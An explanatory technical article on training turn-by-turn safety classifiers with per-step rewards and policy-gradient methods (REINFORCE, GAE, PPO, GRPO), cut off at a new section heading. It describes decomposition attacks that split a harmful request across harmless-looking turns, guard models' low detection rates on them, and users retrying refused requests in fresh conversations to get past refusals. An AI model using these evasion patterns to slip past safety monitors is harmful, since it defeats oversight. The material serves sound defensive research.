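# Per-Step Rewards and Credit Assignment in Training Safety Classifiers with Policy Gradients

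## Safety classifiers that decide turn by turn

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that judges whether a message, a response or a whole conversation is safe. It runs alongside a chat model or an agent (a language model that operates software tools) and reads what the user writes or what the model is about to do. The surrounding software then uses the classifier's verdict to let the text through or stop it.

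Developers build most guard models by fine-tuning general language models on conversations labelled with a verdict, which raises the probability that the model produces that verdict. According to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard were all trained this way, and each sorts text under a fixed list of harm categories. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a verdict, receives a numerical reward for it, and shifts toward verdicts that receive higher rewards. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) and *AdaGuard* (2026) both use this method, rewarding the model for one complete assessment of one input.

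A classifier that must make a decision at every turn of a conversation is harder to reward. Its designers have to choose the reward for each decision and whether earlier errors increase the penalty for later ones. When a conversation ends badly, the training procedure also has to determine which decisions were at fault, a problem called credit assignment. Researchers usually train these classifiers with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's weights to make well-rewarded decisions more probable.

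### Requests spread over several turns

Judging messages one at a time works when a single message contains the harm, but an attacker can spread the harm across several messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as one in which the user splits a harmful goal into sub-requests that achieve the goal together, although none of them does so alone. For example, a user might ask for one harmless fact after another about a private person until the answers together reveal where that person will be and when.

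*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines the failure by three conditions. The session as a whole violates the policy, every turn scored from its own text alone stays below the blocking threshold, and the score from a scorer with access to the history crosses its threshold at some point. The third condition excludes sessions that could not have been caught even with the history.

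A hypothetical example shows why the conversation history matters so much. Suppose that one in a hundred users asking about a topic has a harmful purpose, and that such a user is three times as likely as an innocent one to send each of four messages. A single message raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 1% to about 3%, but a product that blocked every user at 3% would be unusable. If the four messages count as independent evidence, together they raise the probability to 45%.

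Guard models tested on multi-step tasks caught more harmful ones when they saw every step, but still missed most of them. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 harmful tasks for computer-use agents as sequences of steps that each look legitimate, and ran four guard models on the task descriptions. The guards flagged between 0.87% and 4.11% of the tasks when given only the first step, and between 15% and 27% when given all the steps. Three versions of one guard, Qwen3Guard, scored almost the same despite large differences in size, and Feng and colleagues suspect that training data, rather than model capacity, limits detection.

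Pramod and colleagues got much higher detection rates by prompting a general-purpose model to rate how suspicious an agent's current action was. With at most 10% of benign conversations flagged, it caught 78.4% of decomposition attacks when given only the current message and 94.3% when given the whole conversation. The 78.4% is not directly comparable to AgentHazard's 4%, because this monitor checked every message the agent produced, a single flag counted as a catch, and late messages often show the agent doing something plainly harmful. The same Gemma model wrote and monitored the transcripts behind both figures, so the gap between them is more useful than the absolute levels, which deserve some caution.

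Current guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard can take a conversation as input, as Mishra and colleagues point out. *TRACE* (2026) describes a set-up that queries Llama Guard 3 after each reply, giving it the full conversation and an instruction to consider what the requests are building toward. Performance varies widely between models. On multi-turn attacks written by people, Mishra and colleagues measured an AUROC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful session above a random benign one, with 0.5 equal to guessing) of 0.997 for a small Qwen3Guard but only 0.695 for a small Llama Guard 3. The harmful and benign sessions came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart than they would be in live traffic.

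### The task as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats the task as a Markov decision process. An episode is one whole conversation. A turn is one exchange in it, and the classifier makes one decision per turn. At turn $t$, the classifier reads the state $h_t$, which is the conversation so far, including the effects of its earlier decisions. It then picks an action $a_t$, the user writes the next message (the transition), and the training procedure assigns a reward $r_t$.

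Some classifiers use less than the full conversation as the state. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, takes in at most three preceding steps and carries a compact summary from each step to the next.

The actions are to allow, refuse, modify or escalate. Modifying means replacing a risky output with a safer one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that guardrails need this option because refusing can itself do harm. For example, an agent that refuses to steer a car speeding toward an obstacle causes a crash. Escalating passes the case to a human reviewer or a stricter system. The action is separate from the verdict, so MobileGrail outputs one label for whether the step is safe and another for whether to block it. A company may also want to log every harassment attempt, even when the chat model has already refused, a case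 raised in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026).

A classifier that can only allow or refuse each turn can make two kinds of error: a miss, where it allows a turn it should have refused, and a false block, where it refuses a turn it should have allowed.

The policy is the classifier seen as a probability distribution over actions given what it has read, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A classifier that allows some message with probability 0.8 and refuses it with probability 0.2 will, during training, try both and collect rewards for both. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or from a given turn onward:

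$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

The user's intent is missing from $h_t$, and two people with opposite intents can type the same words. Because part of the true state is hidden, the process is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the text is an observation from which the classifier has to infer the intent.

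Researchers who model dialogue this way disagree about how the hidden part behaves. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to ask clarifying questions, treats the user's intent as fixed throughout. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets it change from turn to turn. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models a user's growing dependence on a companion chatbot as five hidden stages, with the system's replies altering the odds of moving between them. A safety classifier can encounter all of these cases. The planner of a decomposition attack has a fixed goal from the start, while other users begin with a routine question and their intent changes as the conversation continues.

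Picano and Niyato's system keeps an explicit belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden stage, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every message. The rise from 1% to 45% above shows this kind of updating. A guard model built on a language model normally doesn't store these probabilities and must infer the stage implicitly from the text. Some uncertainty remains in both cases. At 45%, more than half of the users whom refusing would stop are innocent, which is a good reason to include escalation among the actions. The reward, however, can use information that the classifier lacks, such as a label from an annotator who has read the whole conversation.

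### Whether a decision changes the next message

A classifier's decisions often have no effect on the rest of the conversation, although the formalism so far assumes they do. When a classifier labels stored logs, the user's next message is the same whatever the classifier outputs. Each turn is then a separate classification problem, with an input that grows with the conversation. The best action at each turn is the one with the highest immediate reward, unless the designer links the turns through the reward itself. Feng and colleagues and Pramod and colleagues both test guard models and monitors this way.

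In live use, users react to a refusal as part of the conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this reaction by comparing near-identical prompts that the same deployed model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other half showed no distinguishable effect, though one of them had a positive estimate, which Kireyev traced to users who retried the refused request.

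*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also found retrying in sensitive story requests to chatbots, where 17% of prompts after a refusal repeated the same text, compared with 8% after an answer. Users who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one got past the refusal 7% and 28% of the time, respectively. This is a problem when an episode is defined as one conversation, because a retry in a new conversation is recorded without the earlier history. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users tend to escalate or give up.

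A classifier can therefore do well on stored decisions and change little in use. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails for computer-use agents both ways in *OSGuard*. On 324 isolated actions, the best guardrail chose correctly among "allowed", "unrelated" and "unsafe" 79.9% of the time. They then attached it to a running agent on 45 tasks with hazards planted in the environment. Unsafe completions fell from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), and the share of tasks that the agent completed safely didn't change. Feedback between guardrail and agent doesn't explain the whole gap, since the guardrails were also much less accurate on isolated actions taken from the hazardous tasks. A difference of two tasks out of 45 is also too small to support a firm conclusion, but the 79.9% accuracy would still have been a poor forecast of the guardrail's benefit in use.

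Only the live case is fully sequential, and it is harder to train for because logs don't contain what a user would have written after a refusal that never happened. To learn this, a trainer needs live traffic, a simulated user, or natural variation of the kind Kireyev exploits. Picano and Niyato evaluate their planner in simulation, so the result depends on how closely the simulated users' reactions match those of real users.

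### Per-turn rewards, final rewards and a worked example

A per-turn, or dense, reward comes after every decision, while a final, or sparse, reward comes once, at the end of the episode. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* allows a reward at each turn in its formalism, but its benchmark uses a final reward, evaluating only the last answer.

Take an invented conversation of four turns. Turn 1 is benign and the classifier should allow it. Turns 2, 3 and 4 are pieces of a harmful request and the classifier should refuse them. The only actions are allow and refuse, there is no discounting, and each decision earns a reward under these rules:

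| Decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct (allows a benign turn or refuses a harmful one) | +1 |
| False block | −1 |
| Miss | −2 × (1 + risk score) |

The risk score is a number that passes from turn to turn. It starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 after each miss, so that the penalty for missing compounds. Three ways through the conversation give these results:

| Path | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Return |
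|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: allows everything | +1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −8 |
| B: refuses only turn 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| C: decides every turn correctly | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |

On Path A, the miss at turn 2 gives a reward of −2 × (1 + 0) = −2 and raises the risk score to 0.5. The misses at turns 3 and 4 then give −2 × 1.5 = −3 and −2 × 2 = −4. Path B differs only in the refusal at turn 2, yet its return is 5 points higher. Three of those points come from turn 2, where the classifier receives +1 instead of −2. The other two come from turns 3 and 4, where the penalties for missing are smaller because the risk score is lower.

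The user's messages are the same on all three paths, as they would be in a stored log. The risk score links the turns in this example, so a complete description of the state has to include it. A real user might have rephrased the request or left after the classifier refused at turn 2, which would have changed turns 3 and 4 on Paths B and C.

A single reward at the end of the conversation would carry less information about these paths. Suppose the classifier gets 1 if it made no errors and 0 otherwise. Path C gets 1, and Paths A and B both get 0, although B contains a correct refusal that A lacks. Giving the totals −8, −3 and 4 at the end would preserve the ranking of the paths, but it would be impossible to tell from −3 alone that turn 2 went right and turns 3 and 4 went wrong.

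## How PPO and GRPO turn rewards into updates

Training turns rewards like those on Paths A, B and C into changes to the classifier's weights. For language models, developers often do this with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both refine an older rule, REINFORCE, which samples decisions from the model and adjusts the probability of each one in proportion to the return that followed.

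### REINFORCE

The quantity to increase is the expected return, $J(\theta)$. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of an episode $\tau$ and $G(\tau)$ is its return, then $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$. Nobody can sum over every possible conversation. However, the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient (the direction in weight space in which $J$ rises fastest) into an average that a trainer can estimate from samples:

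$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big]$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the classifier's action probabilities and the probabilities of the user's messages. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the user's messages drop out because they don't contain the classifier's weights. The trainer therefore needs sampled conversations but no formula for how users behave. A decision also can't change the rewards of earlier turns, so each decision needs only the return from its own turn onward:

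$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) introduced the name REINFORCE and proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers the expected reward. His version for episodes multiplies the update for every decision by a single reward given at the end. He found this version especially slow, which didn't surprise him because it spreads "credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

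For a classifier that either refuses or allows, let $p$ be the probability of refusing, computed from a single score $z$ by the logistic function. The derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if the classifier refuses and $-p$ if it allows. Suppose $p = 0.5$ at turn 2 of the example conversation. On Path B the classifier refuses turn 2, and the return from there onward is $1 - 2 - 3 = -4$. The update to $z$ is proportional to $-4 \times 0.5 = -2$, which makes the correct refusal less likely. On Path A it allows turn 2 and the return is $-9$, so the update is proportional to $-9 \times -0.5 = +4.5$, which makes refusing more likely. Averaged over many episodes, the updates make refusing more likely, but the update from a single episode can easily make it less likely.

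### Baselines and the advantage

Subtracting a baseline $b(h_t)$ from the return reduces this noise. The baseline may depend on the conversation so far but not on the action. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big] = b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

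Subtracting the mean reward can reduce the variance of the updates. If the policy is equally likely to refuse a single harmful turn (+1) or allow it (−2), the two possible updates to $z$ are $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $-2 \times -0.5 = 1$, with an average of 0.75. Adding 10 to both rewards makes the updates 5.5 and −4, even though it doesn't change which action is better. Their average is still 0.75, but half of the samples now push toward allowing a harmful message. Subtracting the mean reward of 9.5 makes both updates 0.75, which removes all the variance. With uneven odds, some variance would remain.

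The proof covers any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, so a trainer can't use it to choose among them. In simulations, Williams found that a baseline tracking recent rewards could greatly speed up learning. He also described a failure that occurs without a baseline. If all rewards are positive, every sampled action becomes more likely, so the model can settle permanently on the worse of two actions.

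A natural baseline is the return that the policy expects from the current state, $V(h_t)$. If $Q(h_t, a_t)$ is the expected return after taking action $a_t$, the advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

A positive advantage means the action did better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting updates by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, but nobody knows the true advantage of a decision in a real system.

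Suppose the classifier in the example refuses each of turns 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.5. If it refuses turn 2, it earns 1 immediately and an average of −1.25 over the last two turns, for a total of −0.25. If it allows turn 2, it earns −2 immediately and an average of −2.25 over the last two turns, for a total of −4.25, because the higher risk score increases the penalty for further misses. The expected return at turn 2 is the average of the two totals, −2.25, so refusing has an advantage of +2 and allowing has an advantage of −2.

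### Generalized advantage estimation

In practice a second model, the critic, learns to predict $V$. Its predictions allow the trainer to judge a decision without relying on everything that happened afterwards. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error, which compares the prediction before a turn with the reward received plus the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

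Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors from the current turn onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at each turn:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so the estimate depends on the immediate reward and the critic's prediction for the next state. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(h_t)$.

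On Path B, with an exact critic and no discounting, the errors at turns 2, 3 and 4 are +2, −1.75 and −2. With $\lambda = 0$, the refusal at turn 2 gets its true advantage of +2. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets −1.75 because the errors from the two later misses are added in full. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gets $2 - 0.875 - 0.5 = 0.625$, which is too small but has the right sign.

$\lambda = 0$ looks better with these numbers only because the critic is exact. If the critic had no access to the risk score and predicted −1.75 at turn 3 whatever happened at turn 2, the estimated advantages at turn 2 with $\lambda = 0$ would shrink from ±2 to ±1.5, because the estimate would omit the larger penalty for later misses. Collecting more data wouldn't correct this error. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is unbiased however poor the critic is, but it is noisier. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse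 problem, since it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They also point out that when the goal is the undiscounted total, discounting introduces bias however accurate the critic is. There is little reason to accept this bias in a four-turn conversation.

### PPO's clipped objective

The REINFORCE formula assumes that the current policy produced the samples, so a batch is strictly valid for only one update. Sampling from a language model takes a lot of compute, so trainers want to take several steps on each batch. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report that taking several steps with the plain objective often changes the policy so much that performance collapses.

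PPO compares the current probability of each sampled action with its probability when the batch was collected:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

It then maximises a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The function $\text{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rising once an action with a positive advantage is 20% more probable than before, or one with a negative advantage is 20% less probable. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the clip applies only when the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favours. If an update has made an action with a positive advantage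 less likely, the gradient remains and raises its probability again.

Clipping limits the change in action probabilities but doesn't change the size of the reward. If the classifier refused turn 2 with probability 0.5 and the advantage was +2, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.6. With an advantage of +200, the incentive also ends at 0.6, but until then the gradient is 100 times as large. That gradient changes weights the classifier also uses for every other conversation. Designers therefore can't rely on PPO to moderate an extreme penalty for misses.

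Clipping only loosely limits how far training can change a probability. It removes the incentive to move the probability beyond a set range, but a single large step can overshoot that range, and updates from other conversations can move the same probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while training with no limit scored −0.39, although one task accounts for the negative score. They also tried penalising distance from the old policy instead of clipping, and the best version of that scored 0.74. The policies were small networks controlling joints, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

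If a classifier refuses an attack only 1% of the time, the clip removes the incentive to raise that probability above 1.2% on a single batch. Some recent training recipes therefore set the clip's upper limit further from 1 than its lower limit. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with software tools, does this to help the model learn from low-probability tokens.

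### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The clip resets with every batch because the updated policy becomes the new "old" policy. A refusal probability that starts at 1% and rises by 20% per batch reaches about 95% after 25 batches. This is desirable if the message is harmful, but the policy can drift in the same way toward any behaviour the reward favours.

To limit the total drift, trainers add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The comparison is with a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the standard form for PPO, in which the penalty is part of the reward for each token (a word or word fragment that the model generates in one step):

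$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the original reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The 2017 PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but it measured distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, so it served the same purpose as the clip.

The penalty discourages drift but does not prevent it. With $\beta = 0.04$, raising the probability of a refusal from 0.5 to 0.9 adds a penalty of $0.04 \times \log 1.8$, or about 0.02, per refusal. In the example, the rewards for a correct refusal and a miss differ by at least 3 points, which is far more than the penalty.

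Some recent recipes, including *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), omit the KL penalty to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains a model on mathematics with answer correctness as the only reward. PPO used the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, and a check against a known answer has fewer errors to exploit. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker for safety classifiers because they often learn from labels or scores that another model produced.

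### GRPO

PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train when only the last token of an output receives a reward, because it has to predict that reward accurately at every earlier token. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to avoid needing a critic.

GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

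$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in output $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The rest of the objective follows PPO, with the same ratio and clip. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the objective as a separate term, estimated at each token by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

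This expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Keeping it separate means the group comparison uses only the task reward.

Suppose the classifier processes the example conversation three times and samples Paths A, B and C. Their returns of −8, −3 and 4 have a mean of −2.33 and a standard deviation of 4.92, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.14 and +1.29. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the rewards. The division keeps their relative spacing, which matters when penalties grow within a conversation.

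GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can enlarge trivial differences. Two outputs with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 receive advantages of −1 and +1, as would two outputs with scores of −8 and 4. If the scores come from a model whose judgement varies by a hundredth of a point, noise can therefore produce advantages as large as those from a real difference in quality.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It made a single update after each round of sampling. The current and old policies are identical when that update is computed, so the ratio is 1 and the clip should have had no effect. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, was the only term in the objective that restrained the policy.

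### Groups with equal rewards

If every output in a group earns the same reward, each $R_i$ equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula is undefined. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that accepts only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output. With either fix, the rewards in a uniform group don't affect the update, though any KL penalty still applies to the group.

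For a safety classifier, this removes the signal from conversations that it always judges correctly, which matters little, but also from attacks that it always misses. If it refuses a particular harmful message 1% of the time, 92% of groups of 8 samples contain no refusal, as do 53% of groups of 64. A critic doesn't solve this problem, because training provides no reward data for refusals that the policy never samples.

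Different decisions can also give the same total. In the example, missing only turn 2, only turn 3 or only turn 4 gives a return of 1, since the first miss always lowers the return by 2 points. A group of these three paths produces no update from the reward, even though each path contains an obvious mistake.

### Tokens, turns and episodes

A language-model classifier writes its verdict as tokens, sometimes after reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, distinguishes several levels at which training can define an action. At the token level, each token is an action. At the turn level, the action is the model's whole response, which here means the verdict and any reasoning before it. Episode-level methods assign one value to everything the model wrote in the conversation.

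These levels connect because the probability of a verdict is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If turn $t$ contains tokens $y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,K}$, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid h_t, y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,k-1})$$

Multiplying the left side by a turn's advantage multiplies every term on the right by it too. The simplest way to apply a turn's reward to its tokens is therefore to compute one advantage per turn and copy it to each token the classifier wrote in that turn. The sum must exclude the user's tokens, since the classifier didn't choose them. In lecture slides on implementing these methods, Lambert lists wrong masking, which can let such tokens in, among the mistakes that cause no visible error.

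When PPO uses a critic at every token, the trainer attaches the reward to the last token of the turn, and GAE carries it backward. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 50 positions earlier receives about 8% of the final error directly, and one 200 positions earlier receives almost nothing. The learning signal for early reasoning then depends on the critic predicting a low reward when that reasoning is heading toward a bad verdict. A value of $\lambda$ that works well across four turns can be far too low across several hundred tokens.

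PPO and GRPO also apply the clip to each token separately. If a verdict has ten tokens and each becomes 20% more probable, the whole verdict becomes about six times as probable without any token exceeding the limit. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes two newer alternatives for long outputs. GSPO computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole output, so its tokens are all inside or all outside the limit. CISPO caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing to the gradient. Ivison (2025) listed both, along with DAPO, among current techniques in a November course lecture, *“Modern” RL for LMs*.

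Output length also affects the weighting. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so a 20-token output and a 200-token output count equally. DAPO, as *Reasoning Curriculum* applies it, averages over all tokens in the group, so the longer output gets ten times the weight. Under DAPO, a classifier that reasons at length before refusing but allows messages in a few words would learn more from its refusals.

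GRPO can also use a reward for each step. *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step rewards in a group, then uses the sum of the normalised rewards from a token's own step onward as that token's advantage. This version outperformed the one with a single reward per output on two mathematics benchmarks. The table treats each turn as a step and compares the advantages that Path B's decisions receive under the different methods. The critic rows assume the earlier 50% refusal rate, and the GRPO rows use Paths A, B and C as the group. GRPO's normalisation puts its values on a different scale, so only the signs are comparable across all rows.

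| Method | Turn 2 (correct refusal) | Turn 3 (miss) | Turn 4 (miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | −4 | −5 | −3 |
| Exact critic, λ = 1 | −1.75 | −3.75 | −2 |
| Exact critic, λ = 0 | +2 | −1.75 | −2 |
| GRPO, one reward per episode | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| GRPO, one reward per turn | −1.16 | −1.98 | −1.25 |

Only the exact critic with $\lambda = 0$ gives the correct refusal on Path B a positive advantage. GRPO with per-turn rewards gives it −1.16, because the sum includes the penalties for the two later misses. The group still pushes turn 2 toward refusing, since allowing it on Path A receives −3.75 and refusing it on Path C receives +2.46. Path B's negative value is therefore noise that more samples would average out. Zhang considers a single advantage for the whole output a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs but becomes less informative over many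 turns. Researchers have developed turn-level variants of GRPO for this reason.

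## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training for a single verdict

Many safety datasets already contain the correct verdict for each input, and supervised training can raise the probability of that verdict directly. Policy-gradient training samples a verdict from the model and updates the model based on the reward. For a guard model that judges each input once, this uses the label less directly and corrects the worst mistakes much more slowly.

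### Learning from a confidently wrong verdict

Suppose a classifier chooses between two verdicts and gives the correct one probability $q$, computed from a score $z$ by the logistic function. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is $q$. Supervised training maximises $\log q$ instead, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. The two gradients are

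$$\frac{dq}{dz} = q(1-q), \qquad \frac{d\log q}{dz} = \frac{1}{q}\,q(1-q) = 1-q$$

The logarithm divides the gradient by $q$, so the methods differ most when the classifier is confidently wrong.

| Probability of the correct verdict, $q$ | Gradient from expected reward | Gradient from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
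| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

At $q = 0.01$ the cross-entropy gradient is 100 times as large as the gradient of the expected reward. If the trainer adjusts $z$ in small steps, with the same learning rate for both, raising $q$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many steps with the reward as with cross-entropy.

Larger rewards don't solve this. In the worked example, a correct refusal earns +1 and a first miss earns −2, so the gradient is $3q(1-q)$. This is only about 0.03 at $q = 0.01$, and the larger rewards triple the gradient for every other input too. Within a batch, training on expected reward gives an input at $q = 0.5$ about 25 times the weight of an input at $q = 0.01$, while cross-entropy gives the input at $q = 0.5$ about half the weight of the other.

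GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps somewhat. With very large groups, it raises the average gradient at $q = 0.01$ to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or about 0.10. With groups of 8, the average is about 0.026, because most groups contain no correct verdict.

When a label is wrong, cross-entropy's strong response to confident errors becomes a disadvantage, because the more confident the classifier is in the correct verdict, the harder training pushes it away. Label errors are common enough to matter. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the machine-generated labels on 743 training conversations, which were chosen to be harder than average. A reward based on the same labels would be just as wrong, but it would barely move a verdict that the classifier holds with 99% confidence.

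Developers normally begin with supervised training and add reinforcement learning afterwards. However, too much supervised training can make the model's outputs so alike that all the outputs in a GRPO group earn the same reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which trains a model that answers users rather than a guard model, reports that stopping supervised training early, while outputs still varied, improved the later reinforcement learning.

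Even a well-timed second stage does little to correct the classifier on attacks it confidently allows, so a developer who finds such an attack would do better to add it to the supervised data.

### What a reward can train that a label cannot

Reinforcement learning can train the reasoning a model writes before its verdict. Suppose a classifier uses two lines of reasoning equally often, and one leads to the correct verdict 90% of the time and the other 30%. The expected reward is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3, and training makes the better reasoning more common without anyone writing an example of it. Supervised training needs a written trace to imitate, usually from a larger model, and makes that trace more probable whether or not such reasoning helps the classifier reach the right verdict.

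A reward can also express a penalty that has no useful derivative, though this is less of an advantage for a two-way verdict. If the penalty is 2 for a miss and 1 for a false block, the expected penalty is a smooth function of $q$, and a trainer can differentiate it without sampling. Sampling becomes necessary when the penalty depends on the whole text, such as when a judge model decides whether an explanation supports its label.

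In live conversations, a classifier trained with policy gradients can learn from how users react to its decisions, which stored labels don't record. The guard models below each judge a fixed input, so their results are evidence only about reasoning and costs.

### A comparison on the same data

In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by GRPO, using the same 2 million examples for both. The reward was 0.5 for the right safe-or-unsafe verdict and another 0.5 for the right harm category, with 0.2 deducted for badly formatted output. They tested each model both with the verdict before the explanation and with the explanation first. The table shows F1 scores averaged over eight groups of tests. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flags that were right with the share of harmful inputs the model caught.

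| Training | Verdict first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 79.7 | 80.2 |

GRPO added 0.4 points when the verdict came first and 2.2 points when the explanation came first. This fits the theory well, because text written after a verdict can't influence it. Verdict-first training is therefore ordinary classification, for which cross-entropy already works. When the explanation comes first, the reward can also improve the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

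The 2.2-point gain probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning. The supervised model did worse with the explanation first in all eight groups, and the main *YuFeng-XGuard* recipe trains the model to give its label first, so some of the improvement may come from practice with an unfamiliar order. The best GRPO result is only 0.9 points ahead of the supervised model in its better, label-first mode. The GRPO model also received extra training, and the comparison doesn't include a model that used the same amount of computation for more supervised steps.

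The largest single gain was on prompts in many languages, where the explanation-first score rose from 74.2 to 79.3. Lin and colleagues still left reinforcement learning out of their released model because they wanted a verdict from the first token to keep delays short, and GRPO brought almost no improvement in that mode.

### Rewards that trade one error for another

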